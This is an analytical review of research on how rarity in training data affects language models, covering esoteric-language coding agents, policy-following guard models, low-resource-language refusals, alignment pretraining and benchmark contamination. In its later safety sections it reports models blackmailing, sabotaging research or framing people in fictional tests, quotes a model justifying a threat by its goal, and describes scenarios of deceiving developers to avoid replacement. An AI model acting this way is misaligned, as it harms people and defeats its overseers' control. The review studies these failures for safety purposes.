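The weaker agents gained much less from the workspace, and a standard test would not have shown the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from popular Python projects, all six agents scored between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5 was less than two points behind GPT-5.4 on that test, but 88 points behind on the esoteric languages.

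### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and their instructions to the agents did not suggest it.

A generator helps because Brainfuck has no names for anything. Moving from cell 2 to cell 7 takes five ">" commands, and if the programmer later inserts a cell between them, every such move takes six. A generator can name each cell, track the current position and print the right number of commands.

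Opus 4.6 adopted this method at the fourth Brainfuck problem, which was to add two integers:

1. It wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters by hand, which failed the hidden tests.
2. It wrote a small Python library for naming cells, copying values and making comparisons. The library stored each number as a row of decimal digits with a sign, because one cell can only hold values from 0 to 255.
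3. It used the library to generate a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests.
4. It reused the library on later problems, and fixed mistakes in the Python instead of in the Brainfuck.

This made a rare task mostly a common one, because the agent did the long and error-prone work in Python, which it could write well. It still had to understand Brainfuck's eight commands. o1 narrowed the gap on rare ciphers and acronyms in a roughly similar way, by working through them in more steps.

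To test whether generators caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents also lost command-line access in this test, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved far more than the five problems it had solved in the earlier study. Generators in other languages also worked. The agents did nearly as well with JavaScript as with Python, and Opus 4.6 still solved 55 problems with Rust.

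It is less clear how much generators mattered in Whitespace. Sharma and colleagues say in a summary that the agents solved its problems without a generator and were barely affected by the ban. But an appendix to the paper describes Opus 4.6 writing an 84-line Python tool for producing Whitespace before it attempted the first problem. A script can print invisible characters without adding any visible ones, so if the agents generally relied on such tools, that would help explain why Whitespace went from the only language in which no model solved anything to the easiest of the four.

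### Giving weaker agents the method

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether weaker agents only needed to be told the method. They gave three of these agents a written description of it, based mainly on Opus 4.6's work. In a second test, they added a library of helper code for tasks such as arranging memory cells and printing decimal numbers. The library contained no solved problems.

| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
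|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use a generator once they had the parts, but they couldn't build one from a description alone. The library handles much of the laborious work of writing Brainfuck, so their scores with it are weaker evidence of how well they understand the language. Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing even from working code.

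More chances to run code did not close the gap either. As Sharma and colleagues raised the number of interpreter runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved in both languages, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom.

An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already learned in training. The June results are partly consistent with that, because the agents succeeded by falling back on Python. But the agents also worked out how to control an unfamiliar language within a session, without further training.

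### Rare, or hard by design

Esoteric languages are difficult as well as rare, so low scores in them may not be due to rarity. In Hillel Wayne's example of multiplying two numbers in Brainfuck, the program adds the second number to a total as many times as the first number specifies. Copying a cell empties it, so each round also has to restore the second number from a spare cell. Even a model with plenty of training examples might make mistakes in long programs like this.

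Sharma and Chopra reply that AI has solved olympiad problems and open problems in mathematics, and does well in moderately rare languages such as Rust, so difficulty alone should not push scores close to zero. This is not very convincing, because finding a proof is a different skill from keeping count across thousands of symbols. The June scores also support the objection, since Brainfuck had the lowest average score even though it is the most common of the four languages by either count.

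They concede that they can't show cause and effect. That would take an invented language whose complexity stays fixed while its frequency in training varies, much like the artificial tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into training text. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) ensures that no model has seen its language by using a private one, which models have to learn from one sample program and up to 50 experiments, but it doesn't compare different amounts of exposure.

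Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in 2024, is better for separating the effects of rarity and strangeness, because it is rare only through being new and has a conventional design. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted 155 problems from a standard Python test and compared models given different kinds of help.

| Model | No help | Searches of the documentation | Documentation and running code |
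|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 53% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 66% | 82% |

The first column suggests that rarity can produce very low scores even when a language isn't deliberately strange. Documentation recovered much of that loss, but models given documentation for the esoteric languages still solved only about 1% of the problems. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and problems, but it suggests that much of the difficulty in EsoLang-Bench comes from the design of the languages.

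Being able to run code clearly helped in Cangjie. When Shen and colleagues removed code execution from the full system, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54%, about what it had scored with documentation searches alone.

How much help a model needs also depends on the task. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max could not translate a single program from Java into Cangjie, but they repaired 56% and 63% of faulty Cangjie programs. A nearly correct program already contains most of the grammar that the model would otherwise have to know.

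The same is true of FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a valid program without documentation for any of 100 tasks that depend on FORM's own idioms. On 32 self-contained tasks closer to general symbolic programming, three large models solved 37% to 47%. Both sets use FORM, so the number of FORM programs in the training data could not have predicted the difference.

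### When no interpreter can check the answer

A language's rarity is still a useful warning that a model may fail when it writes a program in a single response. Testing agents in unfamiliar languages also helps distinguish strong ones from weak ones, because the weaker agents mostly failed in those languages despite doing well in Python. But rarity poorly predicts what a strong agent can do when it can run its code, see the result and try again.

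Feedback helps models in ordinary programming languages as well as rare ones. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that error messages from the compiler, the program that checks and translates code, helped GPT-5 more than prompting alone in Idris, an uncommon language with strict rules. *PROBE* (2026) found that compiler feedback helped more than a worked example in ordinary languages, although the average gain was only about 5 percentage points. Rare languages leave more room for improvement because first attempts fail more often.

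These gains depend on the agent being able to run its code, which the interpreter allows, and to check whether the output is correct. Checking is easy when the task is to add two integers, because the agent can work out the sum without running the code.

Many unusual instructions meet neither condition. For example, no error message appears if the library's assistant hints too strongly at how a novel ends. The assistant or a second model could check the draft, but either might misjudge what counts as revealing an ending.

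## Safety specifications that training did not cover

A safety specification is a written statement of what a model must allow, refuse or do. Suppose a hospital tells its assistant never to give drug doses to callers, except to a nurse who reports an overdose. Training data probably contain many refusals to give doses and few examples of this exception, so the assistant may refuse the nurse too. This would be similar to the error an image model makes when it is asked for a clock showing 6:50 and draws the more common 10:10.

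Only some of the evidence on this worry involves frequency. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varies how often a certain kind of document appears in training, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a partial repeat on a stronger model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses each language's share of web text as a rough measure of frequency. The other studies in this section test policies, tasks or formats that are new to the model, but don't measure frequency. They can show that novelty causes failures, but not how much accuracy a model loses with each tenfold drop in frequency.

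### From single rules to invented frameworks

Many companies use a separate guard model to check users' conversations with a chatbot. Older guard models sort messages into fixed categories such as fraud or violence. Newer ones read the company's own policy each time, so the company can change a rule without retraining the model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 invented conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model had to list every rule the conversation violated.

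A longer version of the library assistant's policy shows how the three levels differ. It starts with two rules:

1. Do not reveal how a novel ends.
2. Do not name other borrowers.

A reader mentions the street she lives on and says she returned a novel yesterday. The assistant tells her how it ends, then adds that one of her neighbours has the sequel.

At the first level, each rule stands alone. The assistant broke rule 1 but not rule 2, because it gave no name.

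The second level adds exceptions and conditions. Rule 3 lets the assistant reveal an ending to a reader who has returned the book. Under rule 4, if a reader has mentioned where she lives, any description of another borrower counts as naming them. Rule 3 allows the spoiler and rule 4 makes the remark about the neighbour a violation, so the correct answer changes from rule 1 to rule 2.

The third level keeps this structure but expresses it in an invented framework. The policy might call a novel a "thread" and a returned book a "closed circle", then forbid "cutting a thread" for anyone whose circle is still open. The answer is still rule 2, but the model has to work it out from definitions it has presumably never seen.

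Zhang and colleagues score the lists in three ways. Suppose a conversation violates six rules, and the model lists five of them plus one that was not violated.

- Exact match requires the whole list to be right, so this answer fails.
- Rule matching averages four pass marks of different strictness. With six violated rules, the two looser marks allow one missed rule and one false alarm, so this answer gets half credit.
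- Rule disagreement is the share of rules on either list that appear on only one of them. Here it is two out of seven, or 29%, and lower is better.

The table shows results for GPT-5.5, which had the best average rule-matching score of the ten general models tested. The results exclude the 8% of cases it refused to judge.

| Level | Average rules per policy | Exact match | Rule matching | Rule disagreement |
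|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 70.7% | 10.3% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 56.8% | 15.3% |
| Invented framework | 33 | 12.9% | 32.9% | 30.8% |

Some of this fall is due to length, because a longer policy gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently, with the accuracy that produces 54% on 16 rules, it would get about 33% of lists right at the second level, which has 29 rules, and 28% at the third, which has 33. Its score at the second level is slightly above that estimate, so exceptions may not have made the average rule harder for it. At the third level, its score is less than half the estimate. Other models lost more at the second level. Grok 4.3 fell from 53% to 19%, while the same calculation gives about 32%.

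The invented terms plausibly caused the extra loss at the third level. In one case, GPT-5.5 applied a conditional rule correctly when it was written in ordinary language, but got it wrong after the rewrite. It reported the condition as a violated rule instead of using it to judge another rule.

But the levels also differ in other ways. A different AI model wrote the policies for each level, and the third-level policies are longer. Errors in the answer key would also matter more at the third level. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 28% of the 33-rule lists would contain at least one error. Zhang and colleagues have no human scores for comparison. Rewriting the third-level policies in familiar language, at the same length, would be a useful control.

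Smaller guard models did much better when they judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already gathered. The average rule-matching score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guard model from OpenAI, rose from 24% to 52%, and its score at the second level rose from 12% to 65%. This suggests that the model could apply many of the rules but had trouble finding and combining them in a full policy.

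GPT-5.5's average barely changed, from 54% to 56%, and at the third level it scored about 33% with the full policy and 32% with single rules. So finding the relevant rules was probably not its main problem with the invented frameworks. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high helped more, adding 14.5 points to its rule-matching score at the third level and 5.5 at the second, with little change at the first.

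### The same image under different policies

A guard model can also score well by recognising things that most policies forbid, without using the policy it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by showing models the same image under different policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a picture of a naked body, while a policy for a family site blocks it. The test has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, and the right answer changes with the policy for all but three of the images.

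The researchers also trained their own guard model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B. Half of the cases use policies of the kind it saw in training, and the other half use held-out policies. The paired score in the table gives credit only when a model correctly changes its answer as the policy changes for the same image.

| Judge | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
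| Llama Guard 4 | 52% | 51% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 69% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 78% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86% | 70% | 72.1 |
| People | 88% | 90% | – |

Llama Guard 4, a specialised guard model, almost never changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy of about 50% does not show this, because a model that ignored the policy could be right about half the time.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy was 16 points lower on the held-out policies than on the policies it was trained on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the held-out policies, so those policies were not harder for every model, and some of PolicyShiftGuard-7B's advantage probably came from familiarity with its training policies. But its paired score fell only from 74 to 70, so it had also learned to respond to changes in a policy. Its training included pairs of prompts in which one policy allows an image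 and another blocks it.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, fine-tuned an open vision-language model on one safety policy and tested it on five, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even images of a kiss. After training on the policy that allows everything, the model called every image safe and scored zero on the other four. This is an extreme case of a learned default, but it is hardly surprising because every correct answer in that training data was "safe".

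Piao and colleagues also say that accuracy drops sharply under the most counterintuitive policies, but their scores only loosely support this. Before training, the same model had an F1 score of 70 on the strictest policy and 21 on the second most permissive one. F1 combines the share of unsafe images a model catches with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and it tends to be higher when more images are unsafe. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a model could score 74 by flagging every image, without using the policy.

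### Why safe behaviour transfers less well than skill

An agent has to read a policy and then act on it in tasks that its training did not include. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour transfers to new tasks less well than task skill does, partly because of what safety requires.

If a drone can fly straight to a target, moving the target a metre to the left hardly changes the best flight path. But if the drone also has to avoid a building, the same small move could make it better to go around the left side instead of the right, which changes the whole route. An agent that has practised on a few targets can therefore guess the direct route to a new target more easily than the safe route.

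Slutzky and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified control problem in which safety means coping with the worst possible disturbances. They use the Lipschitz constant, which here is the maximum change in the best way of acting per unit of change in the task. Under certain conditions, this constant is at least *c* times as large for safe control as for control that ignores safety. For some systems *c* is very large, but for others it is below 1, and for those the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In their simulations, the constant was consistently larger for safe control.

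They then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In one setting, the agent flew a simulated drone. In the other, the agent was a language model with about a billion parameters that did customer-service tasks such as creating accounts. The safe teacher for these tasks warned users about invalid email addresses and risky actions. The table shows how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's, using a different scale for each setting.

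| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Drone, avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer service, ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer service, safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On the training tasks, the customer-service agents imitated both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, their error was about 50% higher with the safe teacher than with the other one, and the drone's error was six to eight times higher. A developer who tested only the training tasks would miss most of this difference.

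These errors measure how far the agents' actions were from the teacher's, not how many dangerous acts occurred, so some may be harmless. The agents are also small and learned only by imitation. The researchers did not vary the number of examples per task, so the results cover only tasks absent from training, not rare ones.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. Varying the form of the examples may help. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a request, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions, and used them to train a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with unfamiliar log formats or policies, but barely changed on ordinary requests and replies.

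F1 rose by 57 points on agent logs, which training had included in another layout, and by 61 and 18 points on the two tests with new policies. These gains suggest that counting the training examples of a rule is not enough to predict whether a model will apply it, because the model may have learned the rule in only one format. They don't prove that the model reads policies carefully, since F1 can rise steeply when a model that seldom flags anything starts doing so more often.

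### Harm that a model recognises but does not refuse

When a model breaks a safety rule in an unfamiliar setting, it may have failed to recognise the situation, or recognised it but failed to act on it. Park, Okawa and colleagues drew the same distinction between competence and performance in image models. Aziz and colleagues tested it by giving three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages.

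They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

| Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | English, Russian, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Khmer, Yoruba | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the rarest group of languages, so they were not refusing at random. The drop in refusals of harmful requests varied by model. Gemma-2-9B still refused 70% of harmful requests in these languages, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 29%.

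To see whether the models recognised the harm, Aziz and colleagues looked at their internal activations:

1. They averaged a model's activations for harmful requests in common languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference. This gave a direction that points from harmless to harmful.
2. They measured how far along this direction each request in a rarer language fell. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, often even when the model went on to answer it.
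3. They removed the direction, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests in common languages. When they added it to requests in rarer languages, many refusals came back.

The third step is important because a classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Here, changing the activations also changed the model's behaviour.

Harmful requests in rarer languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model usually refuses. Aziz and colleagues corrected for this with a small classifier that determines when to add or remove the direction, calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. This increased the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points without changing the models' weights.

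A few dozen examples may therefore be enough when a model already recognises the harm. But some failures probably come from missing knowledge, because the models still answered some harmful requests after the researchers added the direction, and in some cases they separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly.

A language's share of the web is also only a rough guide to what caused the failures. Post-training data probably contains few refusals in Khmer or Yoruba, and that shortage could matter more than the shortage of web pages. Aziz and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

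### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch so they could control what the data contained. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much of their training text was about AI systems and whether the AI in that text behaved well.

The test has 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as being honest with its developers or deceiving them to avoid replacement. For 2,671 of these, the researchers had other AI models write thousands of news articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a similar choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The other 1,503 scenarios had no documents written for them.

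| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even on scenarios they were not written for. But the researchers compared only one added amount with none, so the results don't show how the effect changes with the number of documents. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, inserted tasks at many different rates. The results also provide little evidence about a situation that appears in training only ten times, because each matched scenario had around 2,800 aligned documents.

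The 45% rate is close to chance, since each scenario has two options and a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary web text may have had little preference either way, and the added documents taught it one.

Much of the difference remained after all the models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen the aligned documents.

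The timing of the documents mattered as well as their number. Post-trained models made misaligned choices 13% of the time when the documents were added throughout training, and 15% of the time when about a tenth as many were added only in the last 1% of training. The *Hubble* models also retained more of the text that came late in training.

OpenAI's follow-up had less encouraging results. OpenAI trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini: one on 340 million tokens of the same aligned documents, one on the misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics, coding and related tasks, but no safety training. The models still ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller.

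In ordinary chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well, and both matched or outperformed the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. In agent tests, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. Training on more documents about a kind of behaviour can therefore change a model's answers to similar questions without changing what it does elsewhere.

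### Giving the reasons for a rule

No developer can write examples for every situation, so another approach is to explain why a rule exists. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with explanations of why they should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

In the library example, the rule against revealing endings exists because readers enjoy discovering them. An assistant that knows this can work out that a heavy hint is almost as bad as a spoiler, and that a reader who has finished the audiobook can be told the ending, though the rule mentions neither case. A reason may also be easier to learn than a rare rule, because it applies in many situations. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* offers a similar conjecture, that models may tend to learn values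 that come up in many circumstances early in training.

The main objection is that a model can argue its way around a reason more easily than around a plain prohibition. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether a model has followed a reason. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mix of background values and explicit rules.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports some of the most relevant experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. A model's explanation in one blackmail scenario illustrates the objection. The model called the choice "an ethical gray area" and decided that its assigned goal justified the threat.

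The researchers then trained the model on thousands of similar situations in which an assistant resists the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Differences in the number of examples don't explain the gap, because results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

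Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a *user* about an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the first kind. The advice conversations left a rate of about 1%, even though the AI faces the dilemma itself in the test. A list of cases is unlikely to produce this kind of transfer.

These experiments are only weak evidence that giving reasons works better than citing rules. Responses that discuss ethics may also be more careful in other ways. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the advice conversations, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. The unrevised replies presumably contained reasons too, so reasons alone don't explain the improvement. A better test would keep the assistant's actions the same and compare explanations that give the reason for a rule with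 explanations of equal length and quality that only cite it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, while much of the effect in OpenAI's experiment faded. This may be because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's did not, but the documents also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

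A model can learn to state its values before it reliably acts on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents that said it had certain traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The most successful trait document also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them, but the team did not test whether those explanations caused its success.

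The same team found that adding examples of a desirable behaviour can make it the default. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each training example was reasonable by itself. But the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" A developer who adds many examples of the hospital's exception for nurses could cause a similar problem, unless the data also include plenty of callers who should not get an answer.

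## Designing evaluations that account for training exposure

Suppose a hospital's assistant may give drug doses only to nurses who report an overdose. If the hospital tests it on 1,000 calls, 990 from ordinary callers and ten from these nurses, the assistant can score 99% by refusing everyone. When most of a test consists of familiar requests, a high average is weak evidence of how the assistant handles unusual ones.

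A test can also be familiar because its questions, or close equivalents, are in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers usually look for it by matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a search for training documents that share eight consecutive words or word pieces with a test question. The search found matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset, but the developers acknowledge that it can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that solution fragments, online discussions and synthetic data based on the questions can also remain after exact copies are removed.

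### Searching for semantic duplicates

A semantic duplicate is a training item with the same content as a test item but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such items in the data behind Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what they train it on. They used four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competition programming), MuSR (murder mysteries told as long stories) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). The search had three steps:

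1. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. This covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. For each test problem, the researchers ranked the training texts by similarity. For the two programming benchmarks, they then took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets.
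3. An AI model judged whether each candidate posed the same task, posed a broader task that includes it, or supplied the key idea. A second AI model rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

One MBPP problem, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contain a different program that does the same thing and is described in different words.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the text-matching methods from recent model releases, no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, and all the methods together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, but they found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles word for word in the reinforcement learning data, an error that Olmo's developers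 have since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the CodeForces figure could also be too high. A manual check found that the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. Even if the second check cut that error rate to 0.3%, about 78% of problems would have at least one false duplicate, because each problem has 500 candidates. The MBPP figure is less likely to be too high, because about 40% of the sampled close matches counted as duplicates.

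### Training on the duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split three of the benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark: other detective stories for MuSR, school science questions for ZebraLogic, and other Python exercises for MBPP. As a control, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts most similar to the test problems that did not duplicate them.

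| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Half trained on | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 88% | 88% | 30% |
| MuSR, similar texts | – | 69% | 25% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 37% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39% | 36% | 49% |
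| ZebraLogic, similar texts | – | 23% | – |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |
| MBPP, similar texts | – | 49% | 53% |

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization when it extends to a benchmark's held-out items but not to related benchmarks. The clearest case is MuSR, where semantic duplicates raised accuracy on held-out mysteries by 22 points but hardly changed accuracy on the other detective stories. However, Olmo 3 got only 28% of those other stories right, and guessing would get about 24%, so they may have been too hard to reveal an improvement.

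The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on the related Python exercises by 12 points, so it seems to have helped more broadly. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect, perhaps partly because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

Training on similar texts did not produce comparable gains, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that a shared topic is not enough to produce them. This control is weak for MuSR because the closest training texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and a manual review found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery. Training on new murder mysteries with different solutions would have been a better control.

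The held-out half partly makes up for this. For a held-out mystery, a duplicate of a different mystery is just another example of the genre, yet the model improved equally on both halves, so it seems to have learned how to solve this kind of puzzle and not only the answers to particular puzzles. This resembles the effect of task frequency, so deleting the contaminated questions would not make the remaining ones a clean test.

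Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the natural rate of duplication. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then fine-tuned fresh copies with 500 of those examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out mysteries.

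For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data fell from 57% to 51% between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate of 4 in 10,000 also comes from simple Python exercises, which are very common online, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The 10-point gain is therefore a better estimate for popular kinds of test than for unusual ones.

### Frequency bands and matched pairs

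Evaluations can account for exposure by reporting scores by frequency band. Algayres and colleagues built a rare-word test with bands that double in frequency, from words that occur once in the training text to words that occur more than 512 times. Model scores differed in ways that a test of common words would mostly miss. On the word-meaning task, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as wide in the rarest band as in the most frequent one.

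Bands show how accuracy changes with frequency, but they can't establish that frequency causes the change, because rare items may also be harder. For example, a word that occurs once may be in a sentence that gives no clue to its meaning. To exclude such cases, Algayres and colleagues replaced each test word with the invented word "blick", showed a large language model one training sentence that contained it, and asked which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if the model answered all four versions of this question correctly. The filter makes the test fairer, but it removes many of the rare words that are hardest to learn, so the remaining items may understate the effect of rarity.

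The rarest bands may also contain too few items for a reliable average. Kandpal and colleagues omitted bands with fewer than 500 questions from their plots, which is sensible but can remove the rarest questions.

A matched design compares common and rare versions of a task that are equally difficult, so it can provide much better evidence that rarity itself lowers accuracy. McCoy and colleagues did this in their counting test by comparing common numbers with neighbouring ones. When they compared lists of common and rare words, they also matched the number and length of the pieces the model splits each word into.

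Many requests cannot be paired with an equally difficult one that differs in frequency, and requests that seem matched can still differ in difficulty. In White and Arase's grammar test, the rare sentences were harder for people too. On the patterns where the models had done worse, people blamed unknown words for 2% of the pairs they could not decide in the common set and 54% in the rarest set. A matched design with only two or three levels of frequency also provides little information about how performance declines as requests become rarer.

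### Known corpora and neglected material

If the training data are public, a researcher can search them before choosing the test items. Udandarao and colleagues chose rare concepts for *Let It Wag!* this way, and Wiedemer and colleagues chose combinations of objects that never appeared together. Such a test can show that a model succeeds at something its training data did not contain, if the search is good enough.

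That condition is hard to meet. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents that their search had counted as relevant to a question. Only 33% contained enough information to answer it, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Searches can also miss relevant material, as the MBPP duplicates show. Wiedemer and colleagues had to build a separate test for each training collection, so models trained on different collections were tested on different questions, and a lower score could just mean that one set was harder.

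If the training data are secret, a researcher can test a model on material that nobody has much reason to train on, as Sharma and Chopra did with esoteric programming languages. This can show how the model performs on material far from most of its training. However, neglected material, including those languages, is often strange as well as rare.

Once such a test is published, developers could also train on it, either deliberately to raise a score or by accident while collecting public code. Sharma and Chopra, for example, have released all 80 of their problems with the test cases. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshing benchmarks or drawing the items from a growing pool. This protects against copied answers, but their MuSR results suggest that it won't keep a test novel. If training on half of the MuSR mysteries helps a model solve the other half, it will probably also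 help with new ones, so a test of novelty eventually needs new kinds of problems.

### A regression with a difficulty rating

None of these designs removes every difference in difficulty, so the analysis has to account for difficulty. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. In a simple comparison of problems with and without duplicates, some of the effect of easiness would look like an effect of exposure.

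A logistic regression can separate the two, at least approximately:

log-odds of success = a + b₁ × log₁₀(frequency) + b₂ × PMI + b₃ × difficulty.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The coefficient b₁ is the change in log-odds for each tenfold increase in frequency, among requests with the same PMI and difficulty. For a request with several concepts, the frequency can be the geometric mean that Wiedemer and colleagues used. b₂ measures whether requests succeed more often when their concepts appear together more than chance would predict. b₃ is negative if a higher rating means a harder request.

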